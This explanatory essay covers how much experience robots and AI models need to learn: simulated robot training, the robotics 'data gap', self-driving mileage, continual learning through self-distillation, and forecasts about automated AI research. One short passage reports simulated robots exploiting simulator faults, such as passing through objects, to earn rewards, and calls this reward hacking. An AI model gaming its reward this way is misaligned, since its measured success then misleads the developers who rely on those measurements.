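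But the arms could not run faster than real time. Even if they worked day and night, 6 to 14 arms would gain only 1 to 2.3 years of experience in two months. To match OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice in ten months, Google would have needed about 54,000 arms. Each one costs money and wears out, and by the end of the experiment the grippers had worn into visibly different shapes. (This did some good, because the network could not come to depend on the exact shape of one gripper.)

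The additional practice helped. In tests on unfamiliar objects, a network trained on the first eighth of the attempts failed 47.5% of the time. The failure rate fell to 36.7% with a quarter of the attempts, 25% with half, and 17.5% with all of them. The improvement did not come from quantity alone, because the later attempts were more informative than the early ones, which used random movements. Google updated the network only four times during the two months, so most attempts did not have to wait for the results of others.

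Robots that can fall over are harder to train in this way. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) warn in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that long trial and error can damage a legged robot. They developed a method that needs only a modest number of trials and used it to teach a real four-legged robot to walk. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) later cut real-world practice to 20 minutes by training many times on each recorded moment.

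### Thousands of simulated robots

Because real machines are slow, researchers usually train a neural network in a simulator and then copy its weights to a robot. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot, ANYmal, on a single graphics processor. The copies learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes, stairs and obstacles in under twenty.

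For the harder terrain, training took 1,500 updates. Between updates, each robot took 24 steps of a fiftieth of a second, so the total experience was

4,096 × 24 × 1,500 / 50 ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days

Each copy practised for only 12 minutes of simulated time. If the whole run took 20 minutes, the copies moved at about 0.6 times real speed, so all the time saved came from running so many copies at once.

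The copies started on easy ground. A robot that crossed its patch of terrain moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved to an easier one. On stairs, the step height increased from 5 to 20 centimetres across the levels. Robots that completed the top level went to a random level, partly to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

Rudin and colleagues found that adding simulated robots cut the training time almost in proportion up to about 4,000, after which each extra robot increased the simulator's speed by less. With a fixed batch size, adding robots also shortened the stretch of movement collected from each. Learning suffered when the stretches fell below about half a second, because the method evaluates an action partly by the rewards that follow it.

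A simulator never matches the world exactly, so Rudin and colleagues varied its physics. They gave each simulated robot a different amount of friction, added errors to its sensor readings and pushed it every ten seconds. A robot that can walk under all these conditions has a good chance of walking on a real floor, even if nobody knows that floor's exact friction. The real ANYmal walked up and down stairs. But it was less reliable than in simulation, mainly because its map of the ground was inaccurate, and the researchers had to limit its speed.

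OpenAI took this approach much further with a five-fingered robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's networks only in simulation, using a method that automatically widened the range of physical conditions as the networks improved. The network controlling the hand had a memory and showed signs of adapting to the conditions it met during use, a form of in-context learning.

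OpenAI estimated that its robot hand got about 13,000 years of simulated practice with a Rubik's Cube in several months of real time. By comparison, a ten-year-old has been awake for less than six years. Even so, the physical hand solved only about 20% of the hardest scrambles and 60% of easier ones. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the system mainly learned how to move the fingers.

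| Learner | Copies | Wall-clock time | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's arms | 6–14 real | 2 months | At most 1–2.3 years |
| Robot in *A Walk in the Park* | 1 real | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal | 4,096 simulated | Under 20 minutes | 34 days |
| OpenAI's hand | Thousands simulated | Several months | About 13,000 years |

The two walking robots took about the same time to learn, although ANYmal had some 2,500 times as much experience as the other. ANYmal's task was harder, so the ratio doesn't measure a difference in sample efficiency alone. But it suggests that researchers make as little effort to limit simulated practice as they did with games.

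Real robots can now also learn some skills through simulated self-play. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the robotics company Skild AI got robots to play football in the real world after more than 140 simulated years of self-play. The robots had first practised drills based on human movements, much as AlphaStar began by imitating people.

### Why hands are harder than legs

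Walking skills learned in simulation carry over to real robots fairly well, but skills for handling objects often do not. One reason is that forces change abruptly on contact, so an error of a millimetre in a finger's simulated position can determine whether the finger misses a cup or tips it over. Friction also depends on dust, moisture and wear, which simulators usually leave out. A walking robot can correct a slip with its next step, but a robot hand may drop a slipping cup before it can correct its grip.

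Simulating contact also takes a lot of computation. In Rudin and colleagues' simulator, much of the time went on detecting which surfaces touched, so they modelled collisions only for the robot's feet, lower legs, knees and body. The simulation ran about half as fast in the first minutes of training, when the robots were crowded together and often fell. Simulating a hand holding an object also involves many points of contact at once.

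Soft objects are also hard to simulate. Six numbers describe where a rigid box is and which way it faces, but a towel can bend anywhere and touch itself, so a simulator has to track thousands of points and estimate how the fabric between them stretches and folds. A robot that practises on a simulated towel with slightly wrong stiffness may learn a grip that fails on a real one.

Some errors come from things nobody thought to simulate. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface but struggled on a rough, high-friction carpet, so the company bought a lot of carpets. Fetch Robotics had simulated a warehouse in which people always went to the nearest robot. Real people didn't always do this, and the small difference greatly affected how well the company's software worked.

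A learner may also exploit errors in the simulator, which is a form of reward hacking. Einsia AI (2026) warns in a press release that simulated robots may earn rewards by passing through objects. The company used AI agents to build 10,807 simulated tasks from videos of real robots, and rejected simulations with such faults. Training on about 17,000 attempts raised a model's success rate on 500 new tasks from 0.8% to 21.2%.

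### The 100,000-year data gap

Nobody has collected a record of what hands feel and do that is comparable to the text available to language models. The roboticist Ken Goldberg quantified the difference in an editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). The 100,000 years is about how long a person would take to read the text used to train a large language model, according to Van der Hoeven's *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*.

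The arithmetic is sound. Reading Llama 3 70B's training text at 240 words a minute without a break would take about 90,000 years. For a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, it would take about 1.2 million years. In the abstract of a later talk, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) gives the gap as a factor of 100,000 instead of a number of years. The two versions agree only if robot models have about one year of data.

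It is less clear that robots need this much data. The estimate treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot practice, but a page of text may condense years of someone's experience, while a robot that sorts parcels for an hour sees much the same thing again and again. Treating the two as equal makes the gap look smaller than it is. But developers train language models on more text than is strictly necessary, and a robot model can start from a trained language model, so it doesn't have to learn from practice what a dishwasher is for. The estimate is best read as the amount of robot data that would match today's text collections, and a capable robot may need far more or far less.

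Robot developers lack varied, realistic experience much more than they lack hours of practice. Simulation could easily supply the hours. At the rate Rudin and colleagues achieved with simulated walking robots, about 500 graphics processors could produce 100,000 years of experience in a month. But most of it would be walking on simulated ground, which wouldn't teach a robot to fold a shirt.

Videos of people offer more variety, but they show how a hand moves, not how hard it presses. They also show a human hand, so a robot with two fingers has to work out a different way to do the job. Simulations built from videos, like Einsia AI's, add the missing forces, though only as accurately as the simulator can calculate them.

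Human demonstrations include the robot's own movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes how a person guides a robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, after which a model trained on the recordings can do it. The company Physical Intelligence used this method to teach robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors, which the roboticist had expected both tasks to need. This is good evidence that cameras can make up for some of the missing sense of touch. But each demonstration occupies a person and a robot in real time. If a demonstration takes a minute, 500 of them take a little over eight hours, and teaching ten thousand tasks this way would take about 83,000 hours.

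Goldberg's preferred remedy is to collect data from robots that already do paid work. In the talk *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Goldberg says that conventional engineering can make robots useful enough for companies to buy, and that data from those robots can then improve the next version. Goldberg is chief scientist of Ambi Robotics, and so has a commercial interest in this approach. Collecting 100,000 years of data would still take 10,000 robots ten years of nonstop work, and they would mostly repeat the few jobs they could already do.

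### Learning to drive

Driverless cars are the best-known robots to have collected experience on this scale. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while cars from Google's sister company Waymo have driven for millions of hours. The post puts the difference at a factor of 10,000.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had by then covered more than 270 million miles without a driver. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, a guess for mostly urban driving, that is about 13.5 million hours, or 135,000 times the teenager's 100 hours.

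As with StarCraft, the ratio depends on whether the person's earlier learning counts. By 16, a person who is awake for fourteen hours a day has spent about 82,000 hours learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Counting these hours lowers the ratio to about 165. This slightly favours the machine, because most of those hours had nothing to do with traffic, but leaving them out is far more misleading, because a person can learn to drive in 100 hours only by building on that earlier learning.

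Nor did Waymo need all 13.5 million hours to learn to drive. Its cars had to drive competently before the company could let them carry passengers alone, so many of those hours are use rather than training. (The total also omits earlier driving with a person at the wheel, and practice in simulation.)

The two learners also have to meet different standards. To get a licence, a teenager has to drive for less than an hour without a serious mistake, and newly licensed teenagers crash much more often than older drivers. According to Waymo's own analysis of 270 million miles driven by its cars, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A fair estimate of k would compare Waymo with a person who drives that safely, and few people do, however long they practise.

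Much of the driving also serves to measure safety. Suppose people cause r deaths per mile. If a car is no safer than they are, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when m is about 3/r. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer. A larger fleet can cover the distance sooner, but even perfect sample efficiency would not reduce the number of miles needed.

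### Robots in November 2026

Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots combines most of the replies to Goldberg. The company released it on 10 November with a post, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), DeepMind films a real scene, and its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, turns the recording into thousands of simulated trials. DeepMind adds real demonstrations and 5,000 hours of object-handling data, including touch data that different robots can share. It tested the model on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow and using a pipette, and says that robots can learn new ones in weeks instead of months.

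At two working Mercedes-Benz plants, humanoid robots picked loose parts out of containers and arranged them on trays with a success rate of 96%. This was real factory work, but the task was narrow, and a 4% failure rate is high for a production line. If the rate applies to each tray, a robot that fills 200 trays a day would fail on eight of them. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said that closing the remaining gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

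Sharing touch data matters because robots can't pool experience as freely as copies of a chatbot can. A movement that works for a five-fingered hand may be useless for a two-fingered gripper. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) still described transferring skills from one robot body to another as "incredibly difficult".

General language models have learned to control robots with almost no robot practice. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing and running code. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with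 43.

The results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without moving a package, although Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes that a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and doing a sum on an abacus. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the model pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it with the fingers.

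Tests with robot arms show a similar pattern. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the first version of Astra put a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. On 42 simulated tasks, it did well on those where general knowledge helped, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and badly on those where it had to move precisely. It also had to stop and think for seconds at a time. In another test, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to do a job that a specialised robot model did in seven seconds.

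These results suggest that a robot needs little experience of its own to work out what to do, because a language model can supply that knowledge from text and pictures. So developers probably won't need robot data equivalent to all of Goldberg's 100,000 years. It is much less certain how much practice a robot needs to grasp things and handle soft objects. Five practice runs were too few for laundry, but that is far fewer than the hundreds of demonstrations used to teach robots to insert a key.

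Models trained on a lot of physical data may need fewer demonstrations to learn a new task. In August, the companies Generalist and Skild both showed models that could carry out a new task after a single human demonstration. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, credited much of this ability to the physical data its model was trained on. If he is right, robots may come to learn as language models do, from a very large amount of experience gathered once and then only a little more for each new job.

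Some failures have causes other than a lack of practice. The testing company Robocurve gave Astra better software for controlling two real robot arms, without changing the model's weights. The software let Astra send several commands without reasoning between them. Laurente-Ticong reports that Astra then stood three bottles upright in 10 of 10 attempts, up from 5 of 10, and that the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

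## Copies that learn on the job and pool what they learn

Feedback in office work is also slow. A new employee may wait days for a client's reply and months to find out whether a project succeeded, and managers often say that a recruit takes six months to become worth the salary. A model learning the job from experience would have to wait just as long for the client, but copies of it could work in thousands of different jobs at once. The boldest forecast about parallel learning is based on this possibility.

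In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that once models can learn at work as people do, companies will put copies into jobs throughout the economy. The copies would "amalgamate their learnings", so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent (far more capable than any person), even if its algorithms didn't improve further.

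Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar system in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He imagined releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether merging what copies of it learned would cause an explosion in ability. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but wouldn't say how rapid, because the world is big and different parts move at different speeds.

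This forecast could hold even if each copy learns its job no faster than a person. Suppose a model is as sample-efficient as a person (k = 1), and 1,000 copies each spend six months learning a different occupation, as long as a new employee would need. The merged model can then do all 1,000 jobs, which would take one person 500 years to learn. Putting 100 copies in each occupation might also shorten the six months, but only as far as the copies can divide the experience among them.

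Patel himself expects diminishing returns. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that the first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. How much the extra copies add depends on how rare the important events are. If a consultant has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of meeting some unusual kind of fraud, a thousand copies have a 1% chance of seeing a case in a year, while a million will see about ten cases. Merging must then preserve a lesson that only ten copies in a million have learned, and plain averaging does this badly.

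### Why lessons from work don't last

Models already learn efficiently within a session, as the ARC-AGI-3 games showed. Sutskever's student would also have to keep what it learned after the session ended, which is much harder.

One option is to keep everything in the context. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives figures for Llama 3 70B, which stores about 320 kilobytes for every token it has in view. Its weights, by contrast, amount to only 0.075 bits per token of training text, a difference of about 35 million times. This detailed record may help to explain why learning in a session takes so few examples, but it also makes long sessions expensive. A copy that worked through 5 million tokens a day would need about 200 terabytes after six months of working days, or some 1,400 times the size of the model. (Newer designs compress the record, so they need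 less.)

A copy can also write notes for its successors. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 post, argues that short memories, detailed documentation and long contexts could replace weight updates for most practical work. In its example, a model does ten tasks a day, writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each and has room for 500,000 tokens. That space would last 50 days, by which time a newer model might be able to condense the notes.

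Patel objects that some skills can't be written down. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending them away and giving the next student written advice. Nobody would learn to play that way. Much of what an employee learns is easier to record, such as where a company keeps its contracts. Notes could therefore help a model a great deal in many jobs, though probably not in those that depend on judgment built up through practice.

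Weight updates persist, but they usually need far more data than one session provides. Cursor's Tab model gets enough because all its users teach it the same narrow skill. Patel points out that nobody has yet shipped a model that learns different things in its weights for different users. Training on the transcript of a working day isn't much help, because it teaches the model to predict the transcript rather than to do the job better.

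### How a model can teach itself

On-policy self-distillation can turn the lessons of a session into weight updates. In ordinary distillation, one network (the student) learns to give the same answers as another (the teacher). Here both are the same model, but only the teacher has the session in its context.

Suppose a copy has spent a week on a company's accounts and has discovered that a supplier writes the day before the month, so that 03/04 means 3 April. Training would go roughly as follows:

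1. The developer takes a similar task, such as recording a new invoice, along with the lessons from the session.
2. The student attempts the task without the lessons. When it reaches the month, it gives "March" a probability of 90% and "April" 10%.
3. The teacher reads the student's answer with the lessons in view. At every token, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next. For the month, it gives "April" 90% and "March" 10%.
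4. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After enough such tasks, the model writes "April" for this supplier without needing the lessons in its context.

If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the training program tries to reduce

Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

added up over all the positions in the student's answer. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the month it is 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. Wherever the teacher and student agree, it is zero. Training therefore concentrates on what the session changed and has less reason to disturb everything else.

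"On-policy" means the model trains on text it wrote itself. In off-policy training, it copies text written by someone else, such as an expert or the teacher. Self-distillation also gives more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end of a task, because training compares the model's probabilities with the teacher's at every token. And it doesn't need an automatic score, which most jobs don't provide.

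### What the experiments found

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used expert demonstrations as the teacher's extra information. They trained one model on chemistry questions, then on using software tools, then on clinical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' answers, the model got worse at each skill when it began the next, but with self-distillation it kept the earlier skills as it learned new ones.

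They also taught a model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. To answer the indirect questions in the table, the model had to use these facts without being pointed to a particular article. For example, it had to list countries that needed humanitarian aid.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
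| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in view | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation nearly matched a model that could look up the answer. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Its benefit also depended on how well the model learned in context: a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, one with 7 billion did four percentage points better, and one with 14 billion did seven points better. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

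*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that, on programming problems, its method balanced learning and forgetting better than a standard form of reinforcement learning did.

Expert demonstrations are tidier than ordinary work. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a Microsoft team tested something closer to learning on the job, using a method that Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had introduced in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. Each model played two small puzzle games without being told the rules. After each batch of games, it wrote down general lessons from its play, and the training program distilled these into its weights. The improved model then played again.

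In one game, which involved pushing a box to a target, the model solved 7.5% of puzzles at first, 18.2% with its lessons in context and 21.4% after distillation. Distilling the raw transcripts instead gave only 7.8%, so most of the gain evidently came from deciding what was worth remembering. In the other game, a small model reached 31.1% with lessons from its own play but only 22.7% with lessons from a larger model. This is evidence for pooling lessons among copies of the same model, at least while they remain similar.

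Distillation on the model's own answers barely changed its ability to follow general instructions, while distillation on the teacher's answers damaged that ability. But the second game was played on a three-by-three grid, and each round of training used at least 1,280 games. A person who had worked out the rules would solve nearly every grid, so this method was far less sample-efficient than a human.

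Two later studies found more serious problems. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five models that reason at length before answering. The teacher could see worked solutions to mathematics problems. All five models got worse at competition mathematics; the largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%.

The likely reason is that a teacher that can see the solution has little need to stop and reconsider. It gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to use them less. The student then loses the habit of checking its work, which it still needs when it can't see a solution. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm. Shenfeld and colleagues had seen the opposite result on medical questions, where training raised a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, so the damage isn't inevitable.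 It may depend on how much long deliberation helps with a task.

In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own answers using feedback from a teacher model, barely teaches the student anything it never does by itself. They picked problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on the teacher's answers helped substantially, but training on the student's own answers gave only a marginal improvement. If the student never starts on a correct approach, the teacher's feedback can't cover the rest of that approach.

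This makes learning partly sequential. When Hao and colleagues taught models invented facts, the models started learning four-token answers first, then answers of eight, sixteen and thirty-two tokens, because they could learn the later tokens only once they had started to produce the earlier ones. More copies might find a rare correct beginning sooner, but they can't help much if none of them finds it.

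Their remedy is to let the teacher rewrite only the passage where the student went wrong. This improved on the best competing method by 5.65% in mathematics and 7.46% in a simulated household. It looks like a sensible compromise, since a model most needs to learn something new when it fails at work.

All these experiments used fairly small models. None merged lessons that separate copies had learned in different jobs, the step Patel's forecast relies on.

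### What the laboratories have released

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no leading model in early 2026 could learn by updating its weights after release. This still appears true of the largest laboratories' general models. The closest widely used examples are Cursor's regularly updated models, but they are specialised for coding.

*Teaching AI to learn*, an overview on the AI news site Transformer, describes what companies use instead. They store facts about users and mix old material into new training. They can also leave the main weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights for a particular purpose, which takes up about as much storage as a short phone video. Training extra weights works for small adjustments but not for large new skills.

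Google has published several designs in which parts of a network keep learning during use, and two of these models, Titans and Hope, did well in tests. The largest versions built from scratch had about 0.8 billion and 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. On 27 October 2026, Google Research publicised the sleep method described earlier, in which a model goes offline to consolidate what it has learned. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method as research that Google might use one day.

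Part of the obstacle is the cost of running such models. A server saves money by handling many customers' requests together, which it can do because they all use the same weights. If every customer's copy had learned something different, much of this saving would disappear. A company could avoid the problem by combining what all the copies learn into one set of weights, but then each update would change the model for every customer. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

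### Work that nobody can replay

Better ways to store lessons don't help if the lessons are hard to get. Patel argues in a 2026 essay that current methods make fast progress only on tasks that a model can replay thousands of times. Programming suits these methods well because a developer can give a thousand copies the same project with the same missing feature, run them all at once and see what the successful ones did differently.

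An online purchase is just as easy to check, but the shop will block a thousand bots that try to practise on its checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have been slower to master ordinary websites and apps than code. Developers can build imitation shops for models to practise in, and better coding models should make this much cheaper.

Nobody can build an imitation election, lawsuit or new company in the same way. Suppose one campaign message gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and another gives a 55% chance. A learner would need about 1,600 campaigns with each message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from wins and losses alone, and the United States has held only 60 presidential elections.

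Copies could still practise on different cases in parallel, for example by advising thousands of local candidates or working on thousands of lawsuits in the same year. Each case would take as long as it does now, and the learner would have to separate the effect of its own choices from everything else that differed between cases. A commenter on Patel's December 2025 post argued that tens of thousands of copies could learn many jobs faster than a person, even if they needed a thousand times as much data. But some events are too rare for this, and the commenter conceded that nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

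A good learner can also learn before the final result is known. In Sutskever's example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He thinks people have a robust internal sense of how well they are doing, which lets a teenager learn to drive without anyone scoring each manoeuvre. A lawyer can tell long before the verdict that a witness has done badly.

Models are worse at this. Replying to Patel's June 2025 post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that models' learning on the job is held back because they need many examples to learn something and can't reliably judge their own work. He thought both weaknesses were matters of degree and were improving. If he is right, being unable to replay an election will matter less as models get better at learning from each one.

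### Could AI researchers find a better way to learn?

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought accepts that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to master every job. But it expects AI systems to become good enough at AI research to take over most of it. Large numbers of them would then speed up the research inside data centres, and one result would be a learning method that needs no more data than a person does.

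After that, data for most jobs would be easy to collect. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would supply over 300 years of experience. That is roughly 670 times the six months a new employee might need, so it would be enough for a machine with k up to about 670, if watching is as useful as doing. With k at a million, the same plan would need 1.5 million people in each occupation. So the argument depends on the new learning method, because collecting more recordings would not be enough with today's methods.

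Four months of recordings also can't contain all of a five-year project, however many people are recorded. Old records could supply some of what's missing, if the companies kept them.

AI-run research has begun, but people still supervise it. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction.

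Patel had already objected to this plan in December 2025. He found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. A commenter replied that the automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. If people would need another 5 to 15 years, faster coding and experiments might reduce that to between one and three. This reply seems reasonable, because a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it. But it assumes that AI can speed up most of the remaining work.

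A new method would also have to work outside the data centre. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it, which can apply more widely. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was first used for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human brains can also learn subjects far removed from life on the savanna where they evolved, such as string theory.

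The record partly supports this. AlphaZero needed similar numbers of games to learn chess, shogi and Go, within about a factor of two. But these are board games with exact rules, and self-play alone did badly at StarCraft II. The first Transformers for images did worse than older designs unless they trained on very large image datasets. A learning method can therefore work in a new field without being sample-efficient there, and Forethought's plan depends on both. Results can also vary between models, as much the same self-distillation method helped some and harmed others.

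Forethought proposes that AI researchers test whether a method is general by developing it on some digital tasks, then trying it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or government computer systems, and on a few real-world tasks, before refining it again. Success across such varied software would be good evidence that the method is general, although software responds faster and more consistently than people do.

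### The slowdowns that Forethought concedes

The first slowdown Forethought describes comes from new ideas in AI research. Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. When an AI system invents something new, no such material exists, and a few AI-written papers won't make up for that while models remain inefficient learners. AI systems doing research may therefore be worse at using their own discoveries than older human ones.

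The second slowdown involves data quality. Companies now improve training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once models are better than the experts, the models will have to create better examples themselves, which takes more thought and computation.

Forethought expects these problems to slow each step of progress, but it still expects each step to be shorter than the last. If three successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months. The argument holds if every step is lengthened by the same factor. But if that factor grows by half with each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, all three steps take 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant factor, but no one has measured it. Forethought would be surprised if these slowdowns more than doubled the total time.

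It expresses less confidence about the earlier stages. Poor generalisation might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and a shortage of computing power could very plausibly prevent the acceleration.

### Skill from contact with real problems

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an isolated data centre can't produce broad superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI systems that improved themselves against tests would get better at the tests, but nobody would know whether they had improved at anything else.

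AI systems need practice, the argument goes, because text about a job mostly describes it or gives advice about it, and rarely records the steps of doing it. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because a program is itself text. Where no record of the work exists, better sample efficiency doesn't help, because there is no data to learn from.

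Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. People reveal what they want in a market only when they choose between real products, so the information doesn't exist until someone offers those products. Automated researchers also couldn't tell which of two continual-learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

The first point is strong for politics or business. It conflicts with Forethought less than it seems to, because Forethought also expects models to need real data for real jobs. Reed and Forethought mainly disagree about whether a model could start its first job already able to learn quickly. The ARC-AGI-3 results give Forethought some support, since models learned unfamiliar games in few moves, though they may have practised on similar ones. Reed pictures an isolated data centre, but today's companies have models working for huge numbers of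 customers. This gives them the contact with real problems that Reed considers essential, though they often can't train on the resulting data.

### What employers will share

Many AI companies promise business customers that they will never train on their data. A customer that allowed it might be teaching a competitor's assistant how its business works. A law firm or hospital also has a duty of confidentiality to its clients or patients, regardless of price.

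Forethought suggests that AI companies could buy the data, perhaps with their own shares, because the knowledge would be worth more across the whole economy than inside one firm. It has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a separate version for each customer. This protects each customer's secrets but gives up most of the pooling. Suppose a job takes a person 1,000 hours to learn and a machine needs 100 times as much experience. If 1,000 copies divide that experience perfectly, they need 100 hours. If the copies are split evenly among 100 firms that share nothing, each firm's ten copies need 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of nonstop work.

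Some lessons shouldn't be pooled anyway. Knowing that a particular supplier writes the day first in dates is useful at one company but causes errors at another. A merged model would have to learn general skills, such as checking how a supplier writes dates, and keep the particulars in each customer's notes or weights. That would also protect some secrets, but it's often hard to separate a general skill from the confidential cases it was learned from.

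Forethought expects competition to weaken firms' resistance to pooling, because firms that refuse will fall behind those that agree. It guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid research phase. Hospitals, courts and government offices face less competition, so pooling would probably come later there.

### Dated forecasts

The forecasts differ partly because they describe different achievements.

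| Forecast | Made | What would count as confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic: continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | By early 2026 | No precise test given |
| Patel: laboratories will probably release something they call continual learning in 2026 | December 2025 | A release under that name |
| Patel: a possible picture of the end of 2027 | 2026 | An AI works with someone for a week, the base model absorbs the lessons if the user approves, and most improvement comes from use after release |
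| Patel: even odds by 2028 | June 2025 | An AI does a small firm's taxes, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week |
| Patel: even odds by 2032 | June 2025 | An AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person, such as a video editor who knows the channel well after six months |
| Patel: human-level continual learning in another 5 to 10 years | December 2025 | The same ability, between about 2030 and 2035 |

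A commenter on the June 2025 post, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI systems would be learning on the job like humans by the end of 2028. The commenter agreed with Patel about how hard the problem is but expected automated research to bring the solution forward by several years.

With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong if it referred to lasting weight updates in a leading general model. It could look more accurate if good notes and long contexts count as continual learning. Patel's forecast of a release also seems not to have come true for the largest laboratories, unless improved memory features count.

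Patel's picture of 2027 is less of a change from 2032 than it may look, because it requires less. A weekly thumbs-up followed by distillation would be a form of continual learning even if the model still learned much more slowly than an employee. With a million copies at work, the developer would get a million ratings a week but only 52 rounds of learning a year. Tencent's mathematics model needed just six updates, so 52 rounds could be enough for some skills.

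All the tests in the table could succeed even if copies in different occupations never pooled what they learned. A developer could test pooling directly by putting two copies of a model in different jobs for six months, merging what they learned, and checking whether the merged model did each job as well as the copy that had practised it.
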